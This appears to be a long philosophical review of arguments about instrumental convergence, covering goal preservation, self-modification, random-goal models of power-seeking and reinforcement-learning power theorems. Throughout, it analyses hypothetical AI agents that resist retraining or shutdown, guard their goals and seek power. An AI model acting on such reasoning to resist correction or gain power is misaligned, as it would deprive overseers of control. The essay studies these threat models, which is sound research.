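Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, which is choosing ends on the basis of reasons. An ends-rational agent could easily change its goals, for example if it concluded that making paperclips is pointless. But Bostrom can't assume that a superintelligent agent will be ends-rational, because he combines his argument with the orthogonality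 thesis, which allows for brilliant planners that never question their final goals.

So the case for goal preservation has to rest on means-rationality. The objection to it runs roughly as follows.

1. Means-rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals it has.
2. While an agent has a goal, it can take all the means that the goal requires.
3. After the agent abandons the goal, the goal is no longer one that it has, so means-rationality requires nothing for the sake of it.
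4. So at no time does an agent that abandons its goal thereby fail to take a required means to a goal it has.

Their example is Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she reconsiders this goal and abandons it. On Tuesday a friend offers her cake and she declines. There was no cake to eat on Monday night, and by Tuesday eating it was no longer her goal. So although she failed by the standard of her old goal, she never failed by the standard of a goal she had at the time.

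The argument is that abandoning a goal is not irrational, which doesn't mean that any agent will do so. In online discussion of the paper, Southan grants that keeping a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that keeping it is usually rational. The claim is only that means-rationality doesn't forbid abandoning it. In the terms Thorstad applied to Bostrom's thesis, the dispute is about whether Goal Pursuit follows from Goal Realization. Goal Realization itself isn't disputed, since preserving a goal does raise the chances of achieving it.

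The paper's abstract goes further and rejects as false the claim that a rational agent will *tend* to preserve its goals because this makes it better at achieving them. The lack of a rational requirement to preserve goals isn't enough to show that this claim is false, because agents can reliably do things that rationality merely permits. For instance, no rule of coherence forbids a keen chess player to give up chess, but most keen players carry on, and they protect their free evenings partly because they want to play. If the timing argument works, we can't infer that a machine will guard its goals just from its skill at choosing means, but we might still infer it from other facts about the machine.

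### Marian and the blue wall

A critic of the paper simplified one of its examples to show where the argument goes wrong. Marian's goal is to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. She spends the first day painting and doesn't press the button.

According to the timing argument, Marian is never irrational. On day one she has the goal and is taking the means to it by painting. On day two she doesn't paint, but she no longer has the goal. The critic replies that she is irrational on day one, when she decides not to press even though she still has the goal of a blue wall and knows the wall won't be blue unless she presses. Rational people often fail to achieve their goals, so her failure on day two doesn't show that she is irrational. Someone is means-irrational if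 they fail to take a necessary means, and for Marian keeping the goal is one.

Southan and colleagues anticipate this, which they call the delay objection, and concede part of it. They agree that it would normally be irrational for agents to ensure now that they will later lack the means to their goals. If Marian threw her only brush in the river on the first evening, she would wake up wanting to paint and be unable to. But they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself. If Marian loses the goal, she can't later fail to achieve a goal she still has.

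This reason for the exception seems to prove too much. A man might want his house to go to his daughter, know that this requires a will, and refuse to sign one. The house goes to someone else only after he has died and has no goals, so he never fails to achieve a goal while he has it. Yet refusing to sign while still wanting his daughter to have the house is as incoherent as resolving to buy a car and never making an offer.

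The same reasoning would cover shutdown. If a robot has no goals once it is switched off, then when a shutdown stops the coffee from arriving, the robot hasn't failed to achieve a goal it has at the time. Means-rationality therefore wouldn't require it to stay on, even when staying on is the only way to deliver the coffee. This would mean that Russell's remark about being dead would not apply to an agent that wants the coffee delivered and sees someone reaching for the switch, which is hard to believe. Southan and colleagues could limit their exception to the case where the means is the goal itself, which is how they word it, but they would then need some other reason for treating that means differently from a brush, a signature or a working robot.

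They have a stronger case with agents that abandon a goal as soon as they decide to. Coherence permits Marian to give up on the blue wall when she decides not to press the button. If she does, she never both intends a blue wall and refuses a necessary means to it. She will presumably put down her brush as well. Coherence does rule out intending a blue wall all afternoon while knowingly declining to press the button. Ronya avoids this incoherence because she gives up her goal on Monday night, but Marian, as the critic describes her, does not, because she keeps hers until it lapses.

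The difference matters because an AI system whose developers plan to change its goal could easily be in Marian's position. Suppose the coffee robot's goal is that the office has coffee all week, and its developers will retrain it tonight to serve tea. The robot can resist the retraining, stop caring about coffee now, or do what the developers would like, which is to work hard at the coffee today and let them retrain it tonight. Nothing is wrong with this last option if the timing argument succeeds, but if the critic is right, it is incoherent for a robot that cares only about coffee and believes the office will have coffee for the rest of the week only if it resists.

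Either condition can fail. If another robot will serve the rest of the week's coffee, this one doesn't need to keep its goal, just as Marian needn't press the button if a friend will finish the wall. And if the robot also cares about leaving its design to its developers, it may have a better reason to accept retraining than to resist. Developers who want a system that works wholeheartedly until they change it can try to make sure that at least one of these conditions fails, without first settling the argument about Marian.

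An agent could coherently abandon its goal, but the timing argument doesn't give it a motive to do so. Ronya simply decides to drop hers, and her interest in cake gives her no motive to, since she would then eat less of it. An agent with one goal and no capacity to assess it would have nothing to weigh against keeping that goal, unless giving it up happened to serve the goal itself. Something else would have to cause the change, such as a competing goal, further training or an accident. Southan and colleagues' argument is about intentional changes. Accidental changes are not counterexamples to Bostrom's claim, which is only that agents would try to prevent them.

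### Rating the future by present goals

Several people who replied to the paper said that it overlooks how a planning agent evaluates its options. For example, suppose a machine can make ten paperclips today in either of two ways, but one of them will also change its goal to baking cakes. Tomorrow it will make ten more paperclips if its goal is unchanged, or thirty cakes if its goal has changed. Each paperclip counts as one point for the first goal, and each cake counts as one point for the second.

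| How the machine rates its options | Keep the paperclip goal | Change to cakes | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's results only, by its present goal | 10 | 10 | Either |
| Both days, by its present goal | 20 | 10 | Keeps the goal |
| Both days, by its present goal, without foreseeing that a new goal will change what it does | 20 | 20 | Either |
| Each day by the goal it will have that day | 20 | 40 | Changes the goal |

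The second row and the last differ in which goal the sum uses. Let *u*₀ be the machine's present utility function, *u*ₜ the one it will have on day *t*, and *s*ₜ the state of the world on that day. A machine that rates the future by its present goal adds up *u*₀(*s*ₜ) over the days, while one that rates each day by the goal it will have then adds up *u*ₜ(*s*ₜ).

Tom Everitt, Daniel Filan, Mayank Daswani and Marcus Hutter proved results of this kind in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), using a general mathematical model of agents that can alter themselves. An agent that judges each future stage by the goal it will have at that stage, which they call hedonistic, will give itself a goal that is always satisfied. An agent that judges the future by its current goal but doesn't foresee how a change would affect its behaviour may or may not alter itself.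 They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of modifying itself and judges them by its current goal. An agent that meets both conditions will refuse a change that would set back that goal.

One commenter suggested that the timing argument must therefore assume an agent that doesn't look ahead, or one that looks ahead without using its present goal. Southan denies assuming either, or that the argument is about what would satisfy an agent most. On this account, abandoning a goal need not satisfy anything, but it doesn't dissatisfy anything either, because a goal that an agent no longer has can't go unfulfilled for it.

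An agent that chose by this standard would try only to avoid failing at goals it has at the time of failing. If the paperclip maker is certain to succeed tomorrow, keeping the goal and dropping it both lead to no failures, so it has no reason to prefer either. But if there is a 5% chance that the steel won't arrive, keeping the goal carries a 5% risk of failure and dropping it carries none, so the machine should drop it. By this standard, the best thing to do with any difficult goal is to drop it, which would make the machine harmless but also useless. Southan isn't proposing this as a model of how agents decide, and says that no prediction about them follows from the argument. But anyone who wants a machine to carry out long tasks, and can't prevent it from changing its own goals, will want it to judge future results by the goal it has now.

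Even an agent that does this won't protect its goal in every circumstance. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* describes a paperclip maximiser that falls into the hands of a more powerful AI, which cares about ecosystems and orders it to adopt the same goal. If obeying would lead to more paperclips than refusing, the maximiser's present goal favours the change. A maximiser might also do best to change its goal if people would otherwise find out about it and destroy it. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* reports the argument that a maximiser would "never" alter its utility function, but that argument overlooks cases like these. Everitt and colleagues' results concern changes that an agent makes to itself, and they don't rule out cases where the agent's own goal favours a change.

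### What it is to have a goal

Much of this disagreement comes from two different definitions of a goal. In the discussion of the paper, Southan defined a goal as an end that an agent intends to bring about, and a person can drop an intention soon after forming it. The critics mostly meant whatever makes an agent rank some futures above others. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* uses "goal" and "utility function" interchangeably in its discussion of utility functions. On that usage, an agent would use its goal to decide whether to keep that goal.

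A person can have a goal without being committed to keeping it. Someone who intends to learn the piano, for example, can lose interest without regret. But a mother who loves her child would refuse a pill that made her stop caring about him, even if she knew she would feel no loss afterwards, because she judges the future by what matters to her now. Southan could answer that she has other grounds for refusing, since she probably believes that neglecting a child is wrong, and her own life might go worse. Bostrom's thesis can't rely on such grounds, because it has to cover machines that have no moral beliefs and perhaps no well-being. But the mother's refusal doesn't seem to depend on them, since the fact that her child would suffer is enough reason for her to refuse.

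If a goal is a standard for ranking futures, an agent that looks ahead will protect its goal unless changing it would serve that goal or the drawbacks of protecting it are too great. The timing problem doesn't arise, because the agent chooses while it still has the standard. If a goal is only an intention, the timing argument correctly implies that agents can drop their goals without incoherence. But this doesn't excuse an agent in Marian's position, which still has the intention and knowingly refuses a necessary means. Most of the dispute therefore depends on how "goal" is defined, but the critics have the stronger position on the delay objection under either definition.

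A definition can't settle which kind of goal a given AI system will have. One commenter suggested that AI systems will probably have preferences that lead them to protect those preferences, because people are roughly like that, nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that aren't, and current systems already seem to be a bit like that. Southan calls this plausible and says the paper has "a narrow target", the attempt to derive goal preservation from instrumental rationality alone. But Omohundro and Bostrom hoped to say something about any advanced agent, however alien, and an argument from how people build AI systems covers less than that. Omohundro's chess robot will guard its goal because he gave it a utility function and the foresight to apply it to its own future. A system that treats each task as an assignment, and drops it when someone withdraws it, could be just as good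 at choosing means.

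## What follows for agents with randomly chosen goals

Step 5 of the argument is that the other steps hold for nearly every goal. Examples can't establish this, because there are infinitely many possible goals and anyone can pick the ones that support their view. Some writers have looked for proofs instead. They assume an agent that maximises expected utility, draw its goals at random, and work out which choices become more likely. If agents with random goals usually make a certain choice, then that choice serves most goals, in one clear sense of "most".

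Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The first leads to outcome A, and the second leads to a further choice between outcomes B and C. We know nothing about what the agent wants, so we draw the values it places on A, B and C independently from the same distribution. Leaving ties aside, each of the three is equally likely to be the agent's favourite. The agent takes the first door only if its favourite is A, so it takes the second door two times in three. If the second door leads to *n* outcomes instead of two, the agent takes that door with probability *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 90% for nine outcomes and 99% for ninety-nine.

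This agent takes the second door because its favourite outcome is more likely to be behind it, not because it values having a choice for its own sake. The result holds whatever the shape of the distribution, but it depends on counting A, B and C as three separate outcomes and treating them alike.

### Gallow's model

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses this method to test Bostrom's thesis. He grants that a superintelligent agent will have desires and that, unless people design them carefully, we should treat them as a random sample from all possible desires. He then asks whether we should expect the agent to seek survival, resources and the other things on Bostrom's list.

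Like Thorstad, Gallow separates the claim that having such things would help an agent from the claim that pursuing them would be rational, since pursuit takes time and can fail. The claim that an agent "will be incentivised" to get resources can mean either, and he thinks people often argue for the first and then rely on the second.

Some people suggested to him that a superintelligence would acquire resources at a much lower cost. He replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so assuming low costs means assuming something about the agent's desires. His reply is right about a cost such as lost time, which matters only to an agent that wants the time for something else. It is less convincing about the chance of failure, since a more capable agent will fail less often whatever it wants.

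In the model, a world is a way that things might turn out, and *D*(*W*) measures how well world *W* satisfies the agent's desires. If *P*ₐ(*W*) is the probability of world *W* when the agent performs act *a*, the expected utility of *a* is the sum of *D*(*W*) × *P*ₐ(*W*) over all worlds. To sample desires randomly, Gallow assumes that every world has the same expected value, that a world's value is equally likely to be above or below that expected value by any given amount, and that the values of different worlds are independent of one another.

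He also lets the description of a world include what the agent did. An agent calculating pi might prefer not to stop and turn humanity into raw materials, simply because that would interrupt its calculations, and he doesn't want to rule that out. Decisions described in this much detail are "grand world" decisions. In a "small world" decision, two different acts can lead to the same world.

In any grand-world decision, each act is the best one under infinitely many possible desires. For example, an agent that only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible does best not to stop and gather resources. Bostrom claimed only that pursuits like gathering resources are likely, so this is no objection to him. But Gallow also proves that random desires are exactly as likely to favour one act over another as the reverse.

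The proof uses the difference between the two expected utilities, which is the sum of *D*(*W*) × [*P*ₐ(*W*) − *P*ᵦ(*W*)]. Each *D*(*W*), measured from its average, is equally likely to be positive or negative by any given amount. A weighted sum of independent quantities with this symmetry is also symmetric, so each act has the higher expected utility half the time.

No single act can therefore be best more than half the time, because it would have to beat every alternative and it beats any given one only half the time. So this part of the model cannot show that an agent will probably seize resources, however useful they are. Gallow asks only whether some of the *n* available acts are more likely than 1/*n* to be chosen. He also proves that in a grand-world decision each act has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being chosen, which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four.

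### Three biases

With three or more acts, some can be more likely than others to be best. If an act is certain to lead to one world, its expected utility is that world's value, which may be very high or very low. If an act could lead to many worlds, its expected utility is an average of their values, and averages are less extreme. If the values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected utility of an act has standard deviation σ√(Σ*P*ₐ(*W*)²). This is σ for an act with one certain result and σ/2 for an act spread evenly over four worlds. In a choice between one act of the first kind and two of the second, the certain act is best about 40% of the time and each of the others about 30%. Gallow calls this a bias towards leaving less up to chance. The certain act is also the worst about 40% of the time.

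A bias towards keeping choices open appears when decisions come in sequence. In a game with ten prizes, an agent can take each day's prize and end the game, or wait for the next one. If it refuses the first nine, it must take the last. Gallow considers a "resolute" agent, which picks the best overall plan at the start and sticks to it, and a "sophisticated" agent, which predicts what it will choose later and decides today on that basis. Both wait on the first day 90% of the time. The resolute agent does so because nine of its ten plans begin with waiting. The sophisticated agent does so because it compares the first prize with the best of the other nine, just as the agent at the two doors compares A with the best outcome behind the second door.

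The remaining bias is towards keeping one's present desires. Suppose an agent can keep its desires and then choose between prizes *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make it choose *a*. If it cares only about the prize, it refuses the change when it prefers *b* and is indifferent when it prefers *a*. If it may also care about whether its desires change, it compares "changed, with *a*" with the better of "unchanged, with *a*" and "unchanged, with *b*". As in the two-door case, it keeps its desires two times in three. The calculation assumes that the agent rates the future by its present desires. It leaves open whether rationality requires an agent to keep its goals; Southan and colleagues deny that it does.

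Gallow thinks the three biases give weak support at best to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome. An agent can't easily foresee what it will do with an improved mind, so the bias against chance counts slightly against self-improvement. A world without people might be more predictable, but a plan to remove them would depend on how they responded, which is hard to predict. People might also help the agent get what it wants, which counts against removing them to protect its desires. And a bias can make an act more likely without making it likely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but are very unlikely to say either.

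A bias towards keeping choices open is also different from a bias towards survival. In Gallow's example, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. Each time it survives, it gets the same choice again. Suppose there are at most ten rounds, and a resolute agent is equally likely to adopt any of the eleven plans. Ten of the plans begin with roulette, so the agent plays at least one round 91% of the time, even though an agent that plans to play all ten has only a 16% chance of surviving.

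The roulette case shows how strange random desires are. In this model, the value of each world is drawn independently, and a world in which the agent dies is on average as good for it as one in which it lives. But for an agent that wants to calculate pi, nearly every world in which it dies early is bad. Independent draws are very unlikely to produce patterns like that.

### A key, a stone and two locked doors

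In an online discussion of a draft of Gallow's paper, one critic complained that the draft contained nothing like acquiring technology or resources. The critic imagined an agent with a million moves, each making a small change to the world. The agent could use its first move to improve its technology, then make larger changes with the rest. For any two complete sequences of moves, each might be as likely as the other to serve a random goal better, but nearly all the best sequences could still begin by improving technology. So we can infer little about the first move from a result about pairs of complete plans.

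Gallow accepted that an early move can be more likely because more plans begin with it. But he saw a competing bias, since plans for gaining power may leave more up to chance, and he did not know which bias would be stronger in the critic's example. The critic answered that both biases would disappear if every move had a certain result and left the same number of later moves. Better technology would still help in that case, the critic argued, because it would let the later moves do more.

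Whether this answer works depends on what the agent can care about. Suppose an agent can pick up either a key or a stone, and must then try one of two locked doors. With the key, it can get into room B or room C. With the stone, it stays in the hall whichever door it tries. Each move has a certain outcome, and the agent has two moves available after picking up either object.

| What the agent can care about | Separate outcomes | Chance that it picks up the key |
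|---|---|---|
| Only where it ends up | Hall, room B, room C | 2/3 |
| Everything it does on the way as well | Key or stone, with either door | 1/2 |

The key is just as useful in the second case, but it doesn't affect the odds, because a random agent is as likely to love trying the left-hand door with a stone as to love being in room B. So the critic's technology can create a large bias in small-world decisions but creates none in grand-world decisions.

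The goals in Bostrom's and Omohundro's examples are indifferent to nearly all such details, though Gallow is right that real agents could care about them. A robot that wants coffee delivered doesn't care which hand it used to press the lift button. Other readers of the draft made a similar point about independence, arguing that an agent will usually value similar worlds similarly. When another reader doubted that the model corresponded to reality, Gallow asked what distribution he should use instead. He had chosen the most natural one he could think of, trying to be charitable to Bostrom. His question is a fair challenge to anyone who says "most goals" without explaining how to count them. But his answer about resources changes with the distribution, so his result doesn't show that resources are unhelpful for most ordinary goals.

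Another reader suggested that the biases themselves imply Bostrom's conclusions, since other agents make the world less predictable and survival and resources keep choices open. Gallow replied that this may hold in some decisions, but not in the roulette case. He added that a world without people might offer fewer choices, because other agents tend to force us to make decisions. Thorstad takes up this point and adds that an agent could value open options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe.

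### Tarsney's random agent

Tarsney thinks that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but that nobody had yet made this claim both precise and general. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares had offered a formal model to put "mathematical weight" behind Omohundro's claims. In their model, an agent divides resources among separate regions, each of which changes according to particular rules. Tarsney wants results that don't depend on a particular environment.

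He represents an agent's situation as a tree. At some points the agent chooses the branch, and at others chance determines it. Each path ends in one of at least three final outcomes. A lottery is a set of probabilities for the outcomes, such as a 70% chance of coffee and a 30% chance of tea. At each position in the tree, the agent has a set of lotteries it could bring about through its choices from there on, including random choices between strategies. The agent's goals are the values, from 0 to 1, that it assigns to the final outcomes.

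Tarsney calls an agent's goals randomly generated if they come from a distribution that meets three conditions:

- It is symmetric, so that swapping the values of any outcomes gives an equally likely assignment.
- It is regular, so that it rules out no range of values in advance.
- It gives no probability to an agent that values every outcome equally, since such an agent has no goals.

Unlike Gallow, he doesn't assume that the values of different outcomes are independent. A random agent has goals of this kind, maximises expected utility and breaks ties at random.

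He then defines convergence by how such an agent chooses between two positions, one of which ranks higher in some respect, such as power. The ranking is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower one, strictly convergent if it is more likely to choose the higher one, and absolutely convergent if it chooses the higher one with probability 1. Each claim has to hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

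### Four kinds of power

On Tarsney's account, an agent in a more powerful position can bring about a wider range of lotteries. He gives four ways of making "wider" precise.

| Kind of power | When one position gives more power than another | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | It offers every lottery that the other offers, and more | Strict |
| Interiority | The other's lotteries all lie inside its own set, away from the edge | Absolute |
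| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds after some outcomes swap labels | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds after some outcomes swap labels | Strict |

Proposition 1 covers inclusion, where an agent in the stronger position can do anything it could have done in the weaker one and so never does worse. To show that it sometimes does better, Tarsney takes a lottery that only the stronger position offers. Because agents can randomise, the weaker position's set of lotteries has no gaps or dents, so a flat boundary can separate the extra lottery from it. This boundary corresponds to a set of goals on which the extra lottery is better than anything in the weaker position. The same is true for slightly different goals, and by regularity such goals have some probability. The convergence isn't absolute, because the agent's favourite lottery may be available in both positions.

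Interiority removes that possibility. In the stronger position, the agent can slightly change its favourite lottery from the weaker position in any direction, so it can get a better lottery by moving a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. This works for any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes, as Proposition 2 states.

Both relations are very hard to satisfy, because most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others. The permuted relations cover more cases because they ignore which particular outcomes the agent can bring about. In the two-door example, the second door doesn't offer outcome A, but it offers everything the first door does once A and B swap labels.

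Proposition 3 says that permuted inclusion is weakly convergent. By symmetry, a random agent is equally likely to prefer a set of lotteries or a relabelled copy of it, and adding lotteries to the copy can't make it worse. Surprisingly, adding them may not make the copy any more likely to be chosen. Tarsney shows this with a three-outcome case, where the outcomes here are coffee, tea and water. The agent can go up, which gives it a single lottery, or down, which gives it a choice of two.

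| | Coffee | Tea | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, first lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, second lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Going up leads to one lottery over coffee, tea and water, while going down offers a choice of two. If coffee and tea swap labels, the lottery from going up becomes the first lottery from going down, so going down gives the agent more power. But the chance of water is 1/6 in every lottery, so the agent's choice depends only on whether it prefers coffee or tea. Agents that prefer coffee go up and those that prefer tea go down, and a randomly chosen agent is equally likely to be either. The second lottery appeals only to agents that would have gone down without it, so it doesn't make going down more likely.

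Permuted interiority rules out cases like this. Every agent does better in the stronger position than in the relabelled copy of the weaker one, because the stronger position contains the copy and extra room around it. A random agent prefers the copy to the weaker position half the time, and whenever it does, it also prefers the stronger position. Some other agents slightly prefer the weaker position to its copy, but they also choose the stronger position because they gain more from the extra room than they lose by the relabelling. A random agent is therefore more likely than not to choose the stronger position, which is Proposition 4. Some agents still choose the weaker position because they particularly want what it offers.

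### Why there is no complete ranking

Many pairs of positions don't stand in any of these relations. A score for power that ranked every position would be useful, such as the average probability that an agent could give to each possible event. Tarsney's Proposition 5 is that no complete ranking can be convergent, even if convergence requires only that the agent be at least as likely to choose a position that ranks at least as high as another, and more likely to choose it if it ranks strictly higher.

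The proof compares two positions. In one, the agent can rule out any one outcome, and the rest are equally likely. In the other, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. The table gives the expected utility of each position when there are ten outcomes.

| | Agent that is easy to please (nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | Agent that is hard to please (one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0) |
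|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome | 1 | 0.11 |
| Make one outcome three times as likely | 0.92 | 0.25 |

The agent that is easy to please wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while the agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the only good outcome. A distribution can meet all of Tarsney's conditions and still produce almost entirely agents of either kind. So whichever position the ranking puts first, some such distribution makes random agents more likely to choose the other.

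This limit comes from how little we have assumed about the agent. To compare positions that the four relations leave unranked, we need to know something about how the agent got its goals. For example, suppose the ten values are drawn independently from a normal distribution. Ruling out the worst outcome raises expected utility by a ninth of the gap between the average outcome and the worst. Making the best outcome more likely raises it by a sixth of the gap between the best outcome and the average. The two gaps tend to be about the same size, so the agent will usually prefer to make the best outcome more likely.

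### Are these results trivial?

Gallow warns that some definitions of power make it valuable by definition. If power is the ability to pursue your ends effectively without any downside, it is useful. Birthday candles with no downside are useful too, but we shouldn't conclude that superintelligent machines will collect them. If power means having more options, he thinks it isn't always valuable, because more options take longer to consider and may make others resentful.

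Tarsney points out that the first definition, unlike his relations, depends on the agent's own ends. He admits that Propositions 1 and 2 are elementary, but argues that they matter because they imply that agents will sometimes take risks for the sake of power, and because they cover several of the more specific goals that Bostrom and others have proposed.

A destroyed agent can do nothing more, which leaves it with a single lottery. An agent that survives can usually get the same lottery by doing nothing, so surviving gives it at least as many lotteries and nearly always more. Free information never reduces an agent's options. For example, a robot that learns which corridor is blocked can still act as it would have without knowing. Tarsney is more tentative about resources, which count as power in the sense of interiority only if they help with every goal.

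The argument about survival also involves some idealisation, as Tarsney says, and this matters in the case of the coffee robot. If a better robot will take over only after this one is switched off, then staying on and doing nothing doesn't have the same result as being switched off. The first robot can't choose the lottery in which the better robot brings the coffee unless it can hand over the task or switch itself off. So survival keeps every option open only for an agent that can also choose to stop.

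I think the reply to the triviality charge only partly succeeds. The propositions imply something definite about the risk an agent would accept, but that risk may be tiny. Proposition 2 doesn't guarantee a single level of risk that all agents would accept, because some care very little about which outcome occurs. And, as with Carlsmith's claim that power is useful "almost by definition", we still have to find out what would give a particular agent more power.

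### Near-absolute power

Tarsney thinks his results are most informative about agents that could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position has a higher expected utility for any agent. Real agents could never quite achieve this, but small changes in the available lotteries make only small differences to expected utility, so near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. It would tempt most expected utility maximisers, unless they could expect something very good without it or would have to sacrifice a lot to get it. If future AI agents live in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything close to absolute power, convergence may be much less useful for predicting what they will do.

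Tarsney leaves it to others to calculate how often a random agent would seek power when the attempt might fail. He suggests one distribution for this calculation, in which each outcome's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent can accept a fixed outcome or make a bid for power. If the bid succeeds, the agent can choose any of ninety-nine other outcomes, the best of which has an average value of 0.99. For any number *x* between 0 and 1, the probability that the fixed outcome's value is below *x* is *x*. So the chance that the agent makes the bid equals the bid's average expected utility, which is 0.99*q* + (1 − *q*)*f*, where *q* is the chance of success and *f* is the average value of failing.

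| Chance that the bid succeeds | Agent bids, if failure leads to another random outcome | Agent bids, if failure has the lowest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99% | 99% |
| 50% | 74.5% | 49.5% |
| 10% | 54.9% | 9.9% |
| 1% | 50.5% | 1% |

If failure is just another outcome, most agents will make even a nearly hopeless bid for power, because on average they lose nothing by trying. If failure is as bad as possible, agents make the bid about as often as it would succeed. If we threaten to switch a machine off for trying to gain power, the right-hand column applies only if we know that the machine would hate being switched off, and we can't know this when its goals are completely unknown. Even the right-hand column may not be reassuring, since Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

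One agent can have power without leaving anyone else with less. In Tarsney's example, several friends are ordering a pizza, and each would defer to whatever toppings another suggested, so each has absolute power over the toppings. Agents become rivals for power when they want different things and won't give way, though Tarsney leaves open exactly when one agent's gain means a loss for the others.

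### What Gallow and Tarsney disagree about

Gallow calls the instrumental convergence thesis mostly false, and Tarsney defends part of it, but both say it contains some truth. Their proofs don't conflict, and much of the difference between their conclusions comes from what they count as an outcome. In Gallow's grand-world decisions, two acts never lead to the same world, so one act can't make available everything that another does. Inclusion and interiority therefore never hold between the results of two acts, and Tarsney's first two propositions never apply. Tarsney's agents care about the state they end up in, and several routes can lead to the same state.

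For the goals that people usually discuss, Tarsney's approach seems better. Someone who wants a disease cured will accept many routes to a cure, and will welcome tools that make more of them possible. But an agent can also care about how it gets what it wants, and might, for example, dislike seeking power. Tarsney says that if we allow for such preferences, no goal would be absolutely convergent. He suspects that weak and strict convergence would still hold, since we have no more reason to expect a random agent to dislike seeking power than to enjoy it.

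### Random goals and trained goals

That last assumption is reasonable for an agent we know nothing about, but much less reasonable for one that developers have trained, since they might train it specifically to avoid seeking power. Gallow grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligence would have random desires, but he thinks it is fair to object that an agent trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than some arbitrary thing. The orthogonality thesis doesn't answer this objection, because it covers only which goals are possible. Tarsney says he has given no reason to regard the goals of real AI systems as random or close to random.

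Thorstad raises a related worry about similar theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues on reinforcement learning, a method of training systems through rewards. Those theorems also count how many rearrangements of an agent's values would favour an option, but an agent acts on the values it actually has. Thorstad imagines replacing a machine's single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that it can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. With enough of these states, the same counting method implies that most agents would choose to go there. One could sensibly reply that the machine would regard all those states as much the same, but that means no longer treating every rearrangement of its values as equally likely.

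The two-door example also applies to a trained system. Suppose the first door leads to outcome A, a shutdown that people have asked for, and the second leads to ninety-nine other outcomes. If training has a 90% chance of making the system want A most, and otherwise leaves it with random goals, the system has a 9.9% chance of taking the second door. The random-goals result then describes only the cases in which training fails. But 9.9% is still a high risk if the second door leads to a catastrophe.

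Even when training fails, though, the resulting goals are unlikely to be random. The agent that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests had a goal closely related to its training. A coffee robot whose training went wrong might care too much about speed or customers' ratings, but it would be very unlikely to want to reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron, one of Gallow's examples of a possible desire. Whether such a robot would resist shutdown depends on which mistaken goal it learned. A robot that cares too much about ratings might let people switch it off if they would rate it highly for doing so.

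## Theorems about power in reinforcement learning

The best-known proofs about power-seeking come from reinforcement learning theory. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked whether people imagine that machines would seek power only because they picture machines as human. They proved that in many simple environments, the best behaviour for most reward functions is to avoid being shut down and keep options open. Tarsney works in a more general setting, but notes close parallels between their definition of power and his.

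### States, rewards and policies

A Markov decision process is a simplified world made up of states, such as being in the lift or being in the kitchen, and actions that take an agent from one state to another. Some actions have only one possible result, and others lead to one of several states with fixed probabilities. What happens next depends only on the current state and the action. A reward function assigns each state a number, which is the reward the agent receives for each step it spends there.

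The discount rate, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. A high discount rate means the agent is patient, although the name suggests the opposite. A reward *t* steps away counts for γᵗ of its full amount. If γ is 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for 37%, but if γ is 0.5, a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.1%.

A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Its value is R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …, where s₀ is the first state, s₁ the next, and so on. If chance affects which states come up, the value is the average of this sum. An optimal policy has the highest possible value from every state, but it need not be good for anyone. If the reward is highest when a building is flooded, the optimal policy may be to flood it.

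### A robot with four places to stop

Suppose a robot is in a hall. It can switch itself off there, or go down a corridor and stay permanently in the library, the kitchen or the workshop. Being off is also a state, so the reward function assigns it a reward too.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, on average over a range of reward functions, if it behaved optimally for each. In symbols, where V*(*s*) is the value of an optimal policy starting from state *s*:

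POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

The definition subtracts R(*s*) because the agent can't change which state it is already in. The factor (1 − γ)/γ stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw, and the corridor has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three.

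These figures depend on which reward functions go into the average. If all of them rewarded only being off, the off state would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore take a reward function, shuffle its values among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the shuffled versions favour each action. They say that one action is better than another for "most" reward functions when, whatever reward function they start with, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the first action as favour the second.

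Suppose the four rewards are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the corridor always gives zero reward. The four numbers can be assigned to the four places in 24 ways. If the robot values future reward almost as much as present reward, it will go wherever the 4 is. In six of the 24 arrangements, or one in four, the 4 is at the off state and the robot goes there. In the other eighteen it stays on. This is the same proportion as in the two-door example when the second door leads to three outcomes.

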